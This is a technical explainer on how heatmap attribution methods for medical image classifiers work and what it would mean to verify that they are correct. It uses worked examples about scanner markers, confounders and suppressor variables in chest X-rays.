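# Verifying the correctness of explanations for medical image classifiers

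## Medical image classifiers and the heatmaps used to explain them

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a number for how likely the patient is to have some condition. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which compute this number through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the constants in those steps, called weights, until the outputs fit the labels on many example images. A network has far too many weights for anyone to work out from them why one patient's image got a high number, so developers often add a heatmap, or saliency map, which is a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that supposedly mattered. Several quite different procedures produce such overlays, and "mattered" has a different meaning in each.

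### From X-ray to probability

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) presents an early and fairly simple example. Its network takes a frontal chest X-ray, scaled down to a grid of 224 × 224 pixels (about 50,000 brightness values), and returns a probability of pneumonia. The network's layers slide small filters across this grid to produce feature maps, which are coarser grids where a high value means that the filter's pattern occurs at that place. The last of the 121 layers combines the feature maps into a single score $s$, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts it to a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and 1.2 becomes 0.77.

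The images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Text-extraction software produced the labels from the radiology reports, so the network learned to predict what that software would find in a report. That is close to, but not the same as, predicting whether the patient has pneumonia. Asking which pixels carry information about "pneumonia" in this data therefore means asking which pixels carry information about the label.

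### Gradients and a two-pixel example

An attribution method scores each pixel or feature of an input by its importance to the classifier's output. A heatmap displays those scores over the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally for a network $F$ that maps $n$ pixel values to a number between 0 and 1. Given an input image $x$ and a baseline image $x'$ representing the absence of signal, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of pixel $x_i$ to $F(x)$. This definition leaves "contribution" undefined, and attribution methods differ mostly in how they define it.

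The simplest choice is the gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output would change if pixel $i$ got slightly brighter. A known weakness is that the gradient can be zero for an input that affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though only $x$ could have changed the output.

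Their remedy, integrated gradients, fades the baseline into the image along a straight line, averages the gradient over the whole way, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the flattened function, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. On a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

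For example, a linear classifier might score an image of two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), as $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2$ before any sigmoid. If one patient's image is $(0.8, 0.4)$, the score is $1.6 - 0.4 = 1.2$. The gradient is $(2, -1)$ for every patient, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. For integrated gradients with a black baseline $(0, 0)$, the average slope is also $(2, -1)$ and the distances from the baseline are 0.8 and 0.4, so the attributions are $(1.6, -0.4)$. They add up to 1.2, as completeness requires.

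If we replace the black baseline with a mid-grey one, $(0.5, 0.5)$, whose score is 0.5, the distances become 0.3 and −0.1. The attributions become $(0.6, +0.1)$, which add up to $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$. Pixel 2 has switched from evidence against pneumonia to evidence for it, although the patient and the classifier are the same. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, because brightness in pixel 2 lowers the score and the pixel is brighter than black but darker than mid-grey. Someone who sees only a red or blue patch can't tell which baseline was used. The attributions also don't show why training gave pixel 2 a negative weight. It could be a suppressor variable, a feature that has no association with the disease but lets the model cancel noise in pixel 1.

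Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for photographs because it shows no objects. A black baseline is less suitable for chest X-rays, where air looks roughly black and a collapsed lung shows up as air in the wrong place. The formula gives any pixel as black as the baseline an attribution of exactly zero, regardless of how the network uses that pixel.

### Grad-CAM, relevance propagation, LIME and Shapley values

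Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the network's feature maps instead of its pixels. Let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$, and let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer (the last layer of sliding filters). Grad-CAM averages the gradient of $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions in each map to get a weight for that map, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative values to zero, which is the job of the ReLU function:

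$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In two of the networks they used, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 × 14 cells. When the grid is stretched over a 224 × 224 image, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so the smooth outline of a Grad-CAM blob comes from the stretching and not from fine detail in the calculation. The heatmap also doesn't show evidence against the class. Rajpurkar and colleagues made their heatmaps with Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping, which uses the weights of the network's final layer instead of averaged gradients.

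Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the classifier's score as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin at the output neuron, whose relevance is the score itself. Each neuron $j$ then passes its relevance $R_j$ back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

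$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection, $z_j$ is the total input to neuron $j$, and the small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming too large when $z_j$ is near zero. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives and passes it on, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The pixel scores then add up to the classifier's score, less whatever $\varepsilon$ and the network's constant terms absorb. Bach and colleagues define relevance propagation by constraints of this kind rather than as a single algorithm, so it covers different sharing rules that produce different heatmaps. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the technique to classifiers of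 tissue images, using one rule for the final classification layer and another for the convolutional layers. In its heatmaps, red pixels count for the class and blue pixels count against it.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and make many copies of it with random patches greyed out. They run the classifier on every copy. Then they fit a small linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, and copies close to the original count for more:

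$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

In this expression, $z$ is an altered copy of the original image $x$, $z'$ is its list of visible and hidden patches, $\pi_x(z)$ is its closeness to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that limits $g$ to a few patches. The weights of $g$ are the heatmap. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of visible or hidden patches can explain that. The same would presumably be true of a classifier that relied on the overall exposure of an X-ray.

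Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. The score of feature $i$ is the change in output when $i$ joins a set $S$ of features that are already known, averaged over all such sets drawn from the full set $F$:

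$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

A classifier can't run on part of an image, so $f(S)$ stands for the expected output given the features in $S$. Computing this exactly is hard, so practical versions sample the sets and often assume that the features are independent, although neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are not. Under the independence assumption, a linear model's attribution for pixel $i$ is the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and its average, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$.

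The two-pixel classifier gives these scores:

| Method | Point of comparison | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | black image | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Relevance propagation ($\varepsilon = 0$) | none | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients | mid-grey image | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| LIME (no penalty, constant term in $g$) | hidden pixels turn mid-grey | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
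| Shapley values (independent pixels) | average image is mid-grey | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Much of the agreement holds only for linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley calculation attributes one half to each variable. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Uniqueness proofs don't settle the choice, because both methods have them, under different axioms. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once one has fixed how to represent missing features, only Shapley values satisfy their three conditions. Later work found counterexamples to an earlier uniqueness claim for integrated gradients, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn,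 2023) gives four new sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of attribution methods.

### What people want heatmaps for

People most often hope that a heatmap will let an expert check the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor then compares the list with what she knows. Sundararajan and colleagues made heatmaps for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal photographs. They hoped retina specialists might use the heatmaps to build trust in the network or to decide borderline grades. In the image they show, the rims of the lesions have positive scores and the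 interiors have negative ones. They conclude from this one image, without a separate test, that the network focuses on lesion boundaries.

Heatmaps may also expose flaws in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis, which would be very hard to notice from predictions alone. In an example from outside medicine, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% accuracy on their test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. After they rebalanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The heatmap only showed them where to look,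 and they needed the count to establish the bias. Heatmaps are probably most defensible when used this way.

Some people also hope to use heatmaps to learn about more than the classifier. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists scientific discovery, where a highlighted feature suggests an unknown link with a disease, and the search for intervention targets, where it suggests something to treat. Both uses require the heatmap to be informative about patients, which is a much stronger requirement than being informative about a network.

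Different people also want different things from the same overlay. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration but do not write on its behalf, observe in *Evaluating Explainability* that a developer wants to find causes they can fix, such as an unbalanced training set, whereas a user wants to know whether to rely on the output. Haufe and colleagues add that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses so they can drop the rest, while a physician may want to know whether the model depends on a confounder, a hidden common cause of a feature and the label. Answering the physician requires knowledge of how the data arose, which the network's weights don't contain.

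### Verification, validation and the classifier's own accuracy

Evidence about a classifier is easily mistaken for evidence about its heatmaps. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared their network's accuracy with that of four radiologists on 420 X-rays, taking the other readers' labels as the standard. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of true cases found. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. For the heatmaps, the paper gives six example images with captions by a radiologist, but no measurement. A heatmap can be incorrect for a good classifier or correct for a bad one. Lago and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the image background. A heatmap that highlights the background would describe this bad classifier correctly.

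Verification means proving that an explanation, or an explanation method, meets a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the explanation must satisfy to count as correct for a stated purpose. Completeness could serve as a very weak specification. In the two-pixel example, adding the scores verifies completeness for both the black and grey baselines, although the two sets of scores disagree about the sign of pixel 2. Both proofs are sound, but a clinician still couldn't tell from them whether pixel 2 is evidence for pneumonia.

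Validation means gathering evidence that the explanation is fit for its purpose, such as evidence that radiologists who see the heatmap catch more of the classifier's mistakes, or that developers who use it find bad training data sooner. A proof about the network cannot provide this evidence, because the outcome also depends on the heatmap's readers and on patients. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can show whether an explanation is useful.

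Haufe and colleagues propose an order for these activities. Developers would first find out what users need to know, then state it as a formal requirement, design a method to meet it, analyse mathematically whether the method does so, and test the method on data for which the right answer is known. They would address robustness and other refinements last. Haufe and colleagues class the tests on known answers as empirical validation, but these tests partly resemble verification because they check a method against a formal requirement on a sample of images. Failing such a test can refute a claim that the method is correct, but passing doesn't establish that it is correct for untested images. Haufe and colleagues also concede that nobody can readily prove that the formal requirement captures what the users meant, and the later steps don't remove this limit.

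## What a correct explanation would have to be

Someone who calls a heatmap correct may mean that it matches the classifier's computation, the statistics of the data, the causes of the disease, or what a radiologist would have marked. These mostly agree for a good classifier, but they differ when the classifier has learned something it shouldn't have, which is also when a user most needs the heatmap.

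### A classifier that responds to a scanner marker

Hospital staff use portable scanners to X-ray patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks like CheXNet on X-rays from several hospital systems. One network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital into inpatient wards and emergency department without a mistake. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia classifier could improve its predictions by telling the departments apart. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images that those from the emergency department had inverted colours and distinctive text about the side of the body and the portable scanner.

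Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to treat portable X-rays as more likely to show pneumonia, but they didn't show that any network had. In their data the text would have counted against pneumonia, because it appeared in the department with fewer cases. Their experiments showed instead that networks use differences between hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the centre that supplied CheXNet's images. A network trained on X-rays from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. When the researchers sampled the training images so that both places had the same share of pneumonia, the gap nearly disappeared (0.739 against 0.732).

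Suppose a classifier has learned to detect the portable marker and ignores everything else. Let $m$ be 1 if the marker is present and 0 if not, and let $o$ be 1 if the lung has an opacity, a pale patch where fluid has replaced air, and 0 if not. The score is $s = 4m - 2$, so the classifier returns a probability of 0.88 for any image with the marker and 0.12 for any image without it. For one patient's X-ray, which has both the marker and an opacity, one heatmap highlights the marker and another highlights the opacity.

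Suppose also that patients who are already frail are more likely to need a bedside scan and to catch pneumonia, which makes frailty a confounder. This is realistic. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of classifiers that separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia, suggests that the severity of an illness may affect the X-ray procedure and whether the patient stands or lies down.

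### Five specifications for the same two heatmaps

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the classifier computes. Authors often leave it informal, but Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, discuss a precise minimum, the Dummy axiom. If changing feature $i$ never changes the output, whatever values the other features have, then the feature's score $\phi_i$ must be zero:

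$$f(x_i;\, x_{N\setminus i}) = f(x_i';\, x_{N\setminus i}) \;\text{ for all } x_i,\, x_i',\, x_{N\setminus i} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i = 0$$

Dummy requires the opacity to score zero because the scanner classifier ignores it. Of the two maps, only the marker map is faithful. Dummy doesn't limit the scores of features that affect the output, so it can't be used to choose between the methods that disagreed about the two-pixel classifier.

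The statistical association property (SAP) concerns the data. Haufe and colleagues define it as the requirement that a feature $x_j$ gets a non-zero score $e_j$ only if it has a statistical association with the label $y$:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Both the marker and the opacity are more common in patients with pneumonia, so neither map violates the SAP. A blank heatmap wouldn't violate it either, because the SAP is only a necessary condition and doesn't require a method to highlight anything. The result also depends on the dataset. If a hospital printed the marker on every X-ray, the marker would carry no information about pneumonia, and the map that highlights it would violate the SAP even though the map and the classifier were the same.

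The SAP mainly excludes suppressor variables. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. A faithful explanation would then give age a score, which would violate the SAP. A serious objection to applying the SAP one feature at a time is that interactions can create information that no single variable contains, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out. Suppose a random half of a set of chest X-rays are mirror images, and a classifier must find patients whose heart is on the right side of the body. Neither the heart's position in the image nor the position of the printed side marker is informative alone, but together they give the answer. A heatmap that highlighted either of them would violate the SAP.

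A set of pixels $S$ is sufficient if holding those pixels fixed keeps the classifier's answer fixed, whatever allowed values the others take:

$$\text{for every allowed } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S:\quad \mathrm{class}(f(x')) = \mathrm{class}(f(x))$$

The marker's pixels are sufficient here and the opacity's are not, because erasing the marker changes the classifier's answer. Sufficiency and faithfulness agree in this case, but they can differ. If the classifier answered "pneumonia" whenever it detected either the marker or an opacity, each would be sufficient by itself. The opacity map would then pass a test of sufficiency, even though the classifier would also diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient with a marker. For some networks, software can prove that a set of pixels is sufficient, but the proof holds only for the values its user allowed the other pixels to take.

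A causal specification might require a highlighted feature to be a cause or an effect of the disease, not merely to share a cause with it. The opacity passes because pneumonia produces it, but the marker fails because frailty accounts for its link with pneumonia. Someone looking for a treatment would need a stricter version, in which the feature must be a cause of the disease. Both maps would then fail, since neither feature causes pneumonia. The pixels alone don't show which causal relations hold. If pneumonia, rather than frailty, kept patients in bed, the marker would be an effect of pneumonia and its map would pass the looser version.

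Plausibility is agreement with what a clinician would mark. If $H$ is the set of highlighted pixels and $E$ is the set an expert outlines, one could require the overlap $|H \cap E| / |H \cup E|$ to exceed some threshold. The opacity map passes this test and the marker map fails, but the formula doesn't include the classifier $f$. Haufe and colleagues also note that experts may accept an incorrect explanation, or reject a correct one because the model relies on a real pattern that nobody knows about yet.

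| Notion | What the heatmap must do | Marker map | Opacity map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | highlight what the classifier computes with | correct | incorrect |
| SAP | highlight only features associated with the label | allowed | allowed |
| Sufficiency | highlight pixels that fix the answer | correct | incorrect |
| Causes, looser | highlight causes or effects of pneumonia | incorrect | correct |
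| Causes, stricter | highlight causes of pneumonia | incorrect | incorrect |
| Plausibility | highlight what a clinician would mark | incorrect | correct |

The opacity map would pass every row except the stricter causal one if the classifier responded only to the opacity. So a plausible heatmap is evidence of a good classifier only if there is already reason to think the heatmap is faithful. Requirements also conflict for other kinds of explanation, such as *counterfactual* explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the output. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets out nine axioms for these explanations and proves that no method can satisfy certain combinations of them.

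A map that highlights the marker can also look faithful without showing what the classifier learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version used the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it was uninformative. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. The watermark's presence in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance of that area, and its role in training accounted for at most 3%.

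Highlighting the watermark was arguably not false even for the networks that had never seen one, because their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on half-watermarked images. This argument doesn't apply to test images without the watermark. Clark and colleagues reason that, for the first kind of network, a missing watermark was as good a clue as a visible one, so the empty area should have received about as much importance, but the methods gave it roughly average importance. These were pet photographs, and the effect may be larger or smaller in X-rays.

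### Methods that define the problem they solve

Haufe and colleagues trace much of this confusion to the habit of starting with an algorithm and looking for uses afterwards. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never define which features LIME ought to highlight, so LIME's output becomes the definition of importance and can't be wrong. If a developer reports that LIME highlighted the scanner marker, nobody can say what would have counted as a mistake. A developer who dislikes that result can switch to another method, which will be equally correct by its own definition.

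This criticism applies more to LIME and Grad-CAM than to integrated gradients or Shapley values, whose inventors stated axioms. Haufe and colleagues consider such axioms useful sanity checks that don't define correctness. For instance, one axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and get different predictions. The marker map can satisfy this axiom, but a physician who knows that it does still can't tell whether the marker is related to pneumonia.

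Their more controversial claim is that the SAP is necessary for all the main purposes of heatmaps, from debugging to finding treatments. If they are right, a heatmap that is faithful to the model but lacks the SAP can't reliably serve any of these purposes.

### True to the model or true to the data

Many researchers think an explanation only needs to be true to the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats soundness, faithfulness and correctness as one property, which an attribution has when it identifies what the model really used for its prediction. On this view, the marker map is correct, and using the marker to diagnose pneumonia is a serious flaw in the classifier.

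Shapley values make the dispute concrete, because the calculation needs a value for features that are not yet known. The *interventional* version draws them independently of the known features. The *observational* version, which some authors call conditional, draws values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose that half of all patients have the marker, half have an opacity, and 80% of those with one also have the other. The average score is then 0, and for a patient with the marker the score is 2. If only the opacity is known, the interventional version still expects a score of 0, while the observational version expects $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 1.2$, because a patient with an opacity probably has the marker too. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives the observational values:

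$$\phi_m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2 - 0) + (2 - 1.2)\big] = 1.4, \qquad \phi_o = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.2 - 0) + (2 - 2)\big] = 0.6$$

The interventional values are 2 and 0. The observational version gives the opacity 30% of the credit for a score that doesn't depend on it, so an auditor could conclude that the score depends partly on the lungs. This seems to be the best argument for truth to the model, because an explanation that partly describes the data can make a bad classifier look better than it is.

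The argument against the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that don't occur, such as an X-ray of a bedridden patient from a portable scanner with the marker missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers over this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, arguing that the observational version treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, because unrealistic inputs can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

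Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application, and they test two. In the first, a model predicts whether a loan applicant will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking because the observational one spent steps on features that had little effect on the model. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to those the Lasso had dropped.

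The choice of measure nearly determines which explanation does better in each experiment, since one measures changes in the model's output and the other measures recovery of the process behind the data. This is roughly Chen and colleagues' point, though they still judge truth to the model to be the best choice for most applications. They also found that an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes, spreads the credit among them, so a researcher can sometimes change the model and keep the interventional explanation.

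An explanation can be true to the data in this sense without satisfying the SAP. Haufe and colleagues list observational Shapley values among the methods that give scores to suppressors, so a physician who wants to see only informative features won't get that by switching to the observational version.

An engineer hunting for a bug, an auditor looking for a shortcut, and a loan applicant who wants a different decision from the same model all need an explanation that is true to the model. A researcher looking for unknown signs of a disease needs one that is true to the data, and a researcher looking for a treatment needs one that identifies causes. A physician deciding whether to believe a single output needs to know both what the classifier responded to and whether that feature has a real link with the disease. If the feature is a printed marker, counting pneumonia labels with and without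 it is a better test of that link than any heatmap, which is a reason to keep the heatmap true to the model. That reason is weaker if the feature is a faint texture that has no name and that nobody would think to count.

### Soundness and completeness as measures of correctness

*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) develops the model-only view into formal properties. Explaining is *sound* if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and *complete* if explanations are available for the model's outputs on all inputs. The paper defines both properties for feature importance, counterfactuals and rules, and gives at least one metric for each property and form of explanation, so correctness becomes a matter of degree.

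For the scanner classifier, a sound importance score would rank the marker first. A sound counterfactual would be that the classifier would have answered "no pneumonia" without the marker. A sound rule would be that the marker implies "pneumonia", which is much the same as the marker's pixels being sufficient for that answer. Each of these would be unsound if it named the opacity instead of the marker. Soundness can fail in practice even where one might expect the method to guarantee it. *Explainability Metrics and Properties for Counterfactual Explanation Methods* (Singh, Cyras and Inam, 2022) reports that some methods produced counterfactuals that didn't reach the desired class, so the proposed change would not have changed the answer.

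A blank heatmap can be complete in one sense of the word. The classifier gives patients without a marker a probability of 0.12 because a corner of the image is empty. If that corner is black, integrated gradients with a black baseline scores it zero. Every other pixel also scores zero because the classifier ignores it, so the heatmap is blank. This heatmap satisfies completeness as Sundararajan and colleagues use the word, since the classifier's output is the same as for the baseline. It's hard to see how it could count as an explanation for Singh and colleagues. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses "completeness" for yet another property, how well an explanation generalises to other examples. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) complain in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms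 for the same quantity.

Since these properties concern only the model's inputs and outputs, the marker explanations could score perfectly on them, although the classifier is useless.

### From a clinician's question to a specification

For a hospital whose physicians worry about scanner markers, the six-step process that Haufe and colleagues propose might go like this:

1. Developers interview the physicians, who want to know whether the pneumonia score depends on features with no biological link to the disease.
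2. They turn this into a formal requirement. One candidate is that the method must flag every feature that affects the score but has no association with pneumonia among equally frail patients.
3. They design a method to meet the requirement. This one would need data on frailty as well as the network's weights.
4. They work out mathematically whether the method meets the requirement, and under what assumptions.
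5. They test it on images where they know the right answer, such as X-rays to which they have added markers at a chosen rate.
6. They then improve secondary qualities such as robustness, and present the results in a form that physicians can follow.

Formalising a question can also show that it can't be answered with the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on *recourse*, the smallest intervention on a person's features that would change a model's output. Stating the problem precisely allowed Karimi and colleagues to show that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another, which observational data doesn't provide. They then designed methods that work with partial knowledge.

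The requirement in the second step may still differ from what the physicians meant, and Haufe and colleagues concede that a proof can't readily rule this out. Suppose the physicians ask whether the classifier is looking at the lungs, and the developers take this to mean that changes outside the lungs never alter its output. A verifier, software that proves properties of neural networks, might prove this for a classifier of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. But Zech and colleagues note that X-rays labeled as pneumothorax often show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that detects tubes lying over the lungs could meet the requirement and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

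A proof that the classifier ignores the scanner marker could mislead in the same way. When Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from one hospital into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A classifier might similarly recognise a portable scanner from the general look of its images, without the marker. The developers could add tubes and image texture to the specification, but only once they had thought of them.

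Haufe and colleagues recommend that teams from several disciplines agree on the formalisation while they are still finding out what users need. In *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, Schwammberger calls an explanation correct if it follows logically from provably correct models of the system and its environment, and good if it also measurably helps the people who receive it. Explanations of a pneumonia classifier cannot meet the first condition, because nobody has a provably correct model of patients, scanners and hospital admissions. Researchers could test the second by giving physicians the verified result about the marker and asking them to predict which new X-rays the classifier will get wrong. If the physicians predict badly, either the specification missed what they needed to know or they misread it, and the researchers would have to ask them which.

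## What has been proved about attribution methods

The statistical association property (SAP) requires an attribution method to give a score of zero to any feature that is independent of the label. Haufe and colleagues count a score as nonzero only if it is statistically significant, so a tiny score caused by sampling noise doesn't violate the SAP. A method has the property only if it meets this requirement in every case, so one counterexample shows that it doesn't. The counterexample can be small enough to solve by hand.

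### Two classifiers that need an uninformative feature

The best-known counterexample dates from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe and several co-workers. Haufe and colleagues now call it Example A:

$$X = aZ + H, \qquad Y = Z, \qquad a = (1, 0)^\top$$

Here $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero, variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, and correlation $c$ between its two parts.

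In a chest X-ray, $x_1$ could be the brightness of a patch of lung and $x_2$ the brightness of a patch of shoulder, each measured relative to its average. Pneumonia makes the lung patch brighter but doesn't affect the shoulder patch, so $x_1 = y + \eta_1$ and $x_2 = \eta_2$. Exposure varies between X-rays and brightens or darkens both patches together, so $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are correlated. The shoulder patch can't be used to diagnose pneumonia on its own, but its brightness indicates how much to correct the lung patch for exposure.

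A classifier can make this correction by subtracting some multiple $k$ of the shoulder's brightness:

$$x_1 - k x_2 = y + (\eta_1 - k\eta_2)$$

The subtraction leaves the signal $y$ untouched, so the best $k$ is the one that makes the noise smallest. The variance of the noise is $s_1^2 - 2kcs_1s_2 + k^2s_2^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $k = cs_1/s_2$, and the variance that remains is $s_1^2(1-c^2)$. With Gaussian noise of this kind, no other classifier makes fewer errors, linear or not. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they are

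$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \Big(1 + \big(c\,s_1/s_2\big)^2\Big)^{-1/2}$$

For variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, $k$ is about 1.01 and the weights are about 0.70 for the lung and −0.71 for the shoulder, so the shoulder gets slightly more weight in absolute value. This weight is justified because using the shoulder along with the lung reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises the share of correct diagnoses from 87% to 97%, even though a classifier that used only the shoulder would be right half the time.

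The shoulder patch is a suppressor variable. Suppressors can have the highest scores, so keeping only the highest-scoring features doesn't remove them. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, where the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative feature's.

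In the simpler Example B, $X_2$ is independent of the label $Y$, and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The classifier $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ therefore always returns $y$. Its two weights are equal, yet its output is statistically independent of $X_2$ because $X_2$ cancels in the sum.

### What common methods return for the shoulder patch

Suppose a patient with pneumonia has $x = (2, 1)$, from an X-ray that is about one unit too bright. The classifier's score is $0.70 \times 2 - 0.71 \times 1 \approx 0.69$, and any score above zero means "pneumonia". Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for what a range of methods do in Example A. A few of the formulas contain errors. For example, the one for integrated gradients has squared pixel values, which can't appear when the classifier is linear. Recomputing the scores from the definitions changes some of the numbers but not the finding that these methods mark the suppressor.

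The gradient of a linear function is its weight vector, so the shoulder's gradient score is −0.71 for every patient. Haufe and colleagues credit Kindermans and co-workers (2018) with showing that relevance propagation also reduces to the weights in a linear model. With one layer and $\varepsilon = 0$, each pixel's relevance is its weight times its brightness, so the shoulder's relevance is −0.71 for this patient.

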